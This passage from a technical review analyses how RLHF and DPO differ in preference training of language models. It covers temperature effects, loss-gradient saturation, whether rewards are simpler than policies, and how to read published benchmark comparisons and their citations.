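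DPO needs a new fit for each $\beta$, which mixes two effects. To separate them, take the policy $\pi_0$ fitted at $\beta_0$ and compute what its implicit reward implies at another temperature:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\mu(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta_0/\beta}.$$

For moderate changes in $\beta$, the developer can approximate this policy by weighting samples from $\pi_0$ in proportion to $(\pi_0/\mu)^{\beta_0/\beta-1}$. With log-linear policies and unrestricted parameters, refitting gives exactly $\pi_\beta$. If a refitted language model behaves differently, its class or training depends on $\beta$, and the change in quality is not due only to the strength of the penalty.

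Training often depends on $\beta$. To represent a reward difference of 1, DPO must change the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities by 10 at $\beta=0.1$ and by 100 at $\beta=0.01$. With the same number of steps, the model trained at $\beta=0.01$ may stop far short of its target. The resulting error comes from incomplete training, but it looks as if a low $\beta$ is harmful or the policy class is too small.

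In the first row of the GPT-2 table, one method may do better than the other without any approximation error. The researchers multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4. For $\pi^*$, multiplying the reward by 4 is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by 4. RLHF had the true reward and both methods could train every layer, so if the full network contains $\pi^*$, they should end at the same policy. But RLHF had a clear advantage at the largest scale. The paper attributes this to DPO's logistic loss, whose gradient follows the regularised value less closely when reward differences are large. At a difference of 4, the sigmoid's slope is about a fourteenth of its slope at zero.

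The same effect of the loss could also explain part of RLHF's lead in the second row, where the policy is half frozen. The control for that row is the fully trained policy at the same reward scale of 1. Only the amount by which RLHF's lead exceeds its lead in the control is evidence about the policy class.

### Are rewards simpler than policies?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes that the win-rate difference in its experiments arises because, for many tasks, judging a response is easier than producing a good one. In the paper's maze example, learning the reward requires data showing that paths which reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all others, while learning the policy requires data on the best direction at every junction. If training tends to need fewer examples to find simple functions, the reward model will learn a simple reward. The second stage of RLHF then has to search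 only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. This benefit would appear even if the reward and policy classes were nominally the same size.

This is a claim about estimation error. According to the paper, the difference would vanish with unlimited data, and it stays at 10 to 12 points because the available comparisons fall far short of what the policy needs. So even if the hypothesis is correct, it isn't evidence that either class is too small.

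The researchers tested two tasks where the advantage should disappear. In one, the model writes two-word summaries, so producing a summary is hardly more complex than judging it. The second stage raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, the reward is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the same order. Anyone who could compute that score from the prompt alone would already know the reference and could copy it. The second stage gave no improvement on this task, although a further pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

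Both results fit the hypothesis, but both also have simpler explanations. The researchers drew the 25 candidate summaries at a low sampling temperature of 0.1. When the summaries had only two words, many of the candidates were probably identical, which would leave the reward model few distinct candidates to rank. In the ROUGE-L task, the score depends on a text that is not given to the reward model, so the learned reward may be poor. Measuring how different the candidates were and how accurately the reward model ranked them could distinguish between these explanations.

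Razin and colleagues challenge a related idea, that implicit rewards are inaccurate because the model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that it need not. Suppose correct responses should score higher than incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$. A policy can achieve this with

$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\mu(\text{correct}\mid x).$$

With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, a policy whose implicit reward correctly identifies every solution may still solve it only about twice in 100 million attempts.

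One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. A Pythia model with a billion parameters learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones. On new networks, the explicit reward was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit reward 99.3%. The implicit model never produced a valid route when asked to generate one itself.

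The experiment refutes the simple version of the argument. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis about summaries, because DPO has to learn the value function $v^*$ along with the reward, and $v^*$ depends on how often the reference policy succeeds. If the reference policy almost never completes a valid route, nearly every unfinished route is equally unpromising, and $v^*$ is close to zero until the last few steps. DPO then has little to learn beyond how to check the finished answer. In the summarisation experiments, the reference policy often writes good summaries, so early words change how good the whole response is likely to be, and DPO has to learn by how much. A decisive test would vary how often the reference policy succeeds while keeping the reward fixed.

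### What benchmark comparisons leave open

Most published comparisons of RLHF and DPO only report which trained model scores higher. In 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues noted in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO and similar methods often led academic benchmarks, while products such as ChatGPT relied on a reward model and PPO. They studied what makes PPO work well, then compared the methods on tasks from dialogue to code generation, and PPO did best on all of them. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap*, the important choices included normalised advantages (the signals PPO uses to weigh each action), large batches and a slowly updated reference policy. Extensive tuning also helped DPO, whose baselines in the summarisation experiments scored significantly higher than those in earlier work.

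*Understanding the Performance Gap* cites Xu and colleagues' finding that PPO beat DPO when it had a perfect reward signal as support for its claim that RLHF has the advantage when the reward is right and the policy class is too small. But a perfect signal also gives PPO correct feedback on every new response, which DPO with a fixed dataset never receives. That feedback could explain the result even if the policy class were large enough. The paper also cites a 2024 study of the Tulu 2 models by Ivison and colleagues, in which RLHF could beat DPO given a good reward model. This shows that the quality of the learned reward matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of a larger reward class from that of more or better data.

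The paper cites the original DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues as an example of the opposite case, where the reward model is too weak. In those experiments, DPO outperformed PPO, whose reward model was based on GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. But in the film review experiment, DPO also outperformed a version of PPO that used the true reward. Poor optimisation by PPO can explain that result, but a weak reward model can't.

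The same list includes Razin and colleagues' comparison of explicit and implicit rewards as support for the claim that DPO needs more data to learn a reward. The citation names a different paper by Razin but describes the models and datasets used in this one. Razin and colleagues did find that implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones on ordinary chat data, but they attribute this to wording and did not vary the number of comparisons to test the data requirement.

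To measure approximation error alone, an experiment would need a known reward and a fixed set of pairs shared by both methods. It would add labels to those pairs until the error levelled off, train every model to convergence, and change the capacity of only one class at a time. The GPT-2 study comes closest because it uses a known reward and frozen layers, but it gives the two methods different data in half of its conditions.
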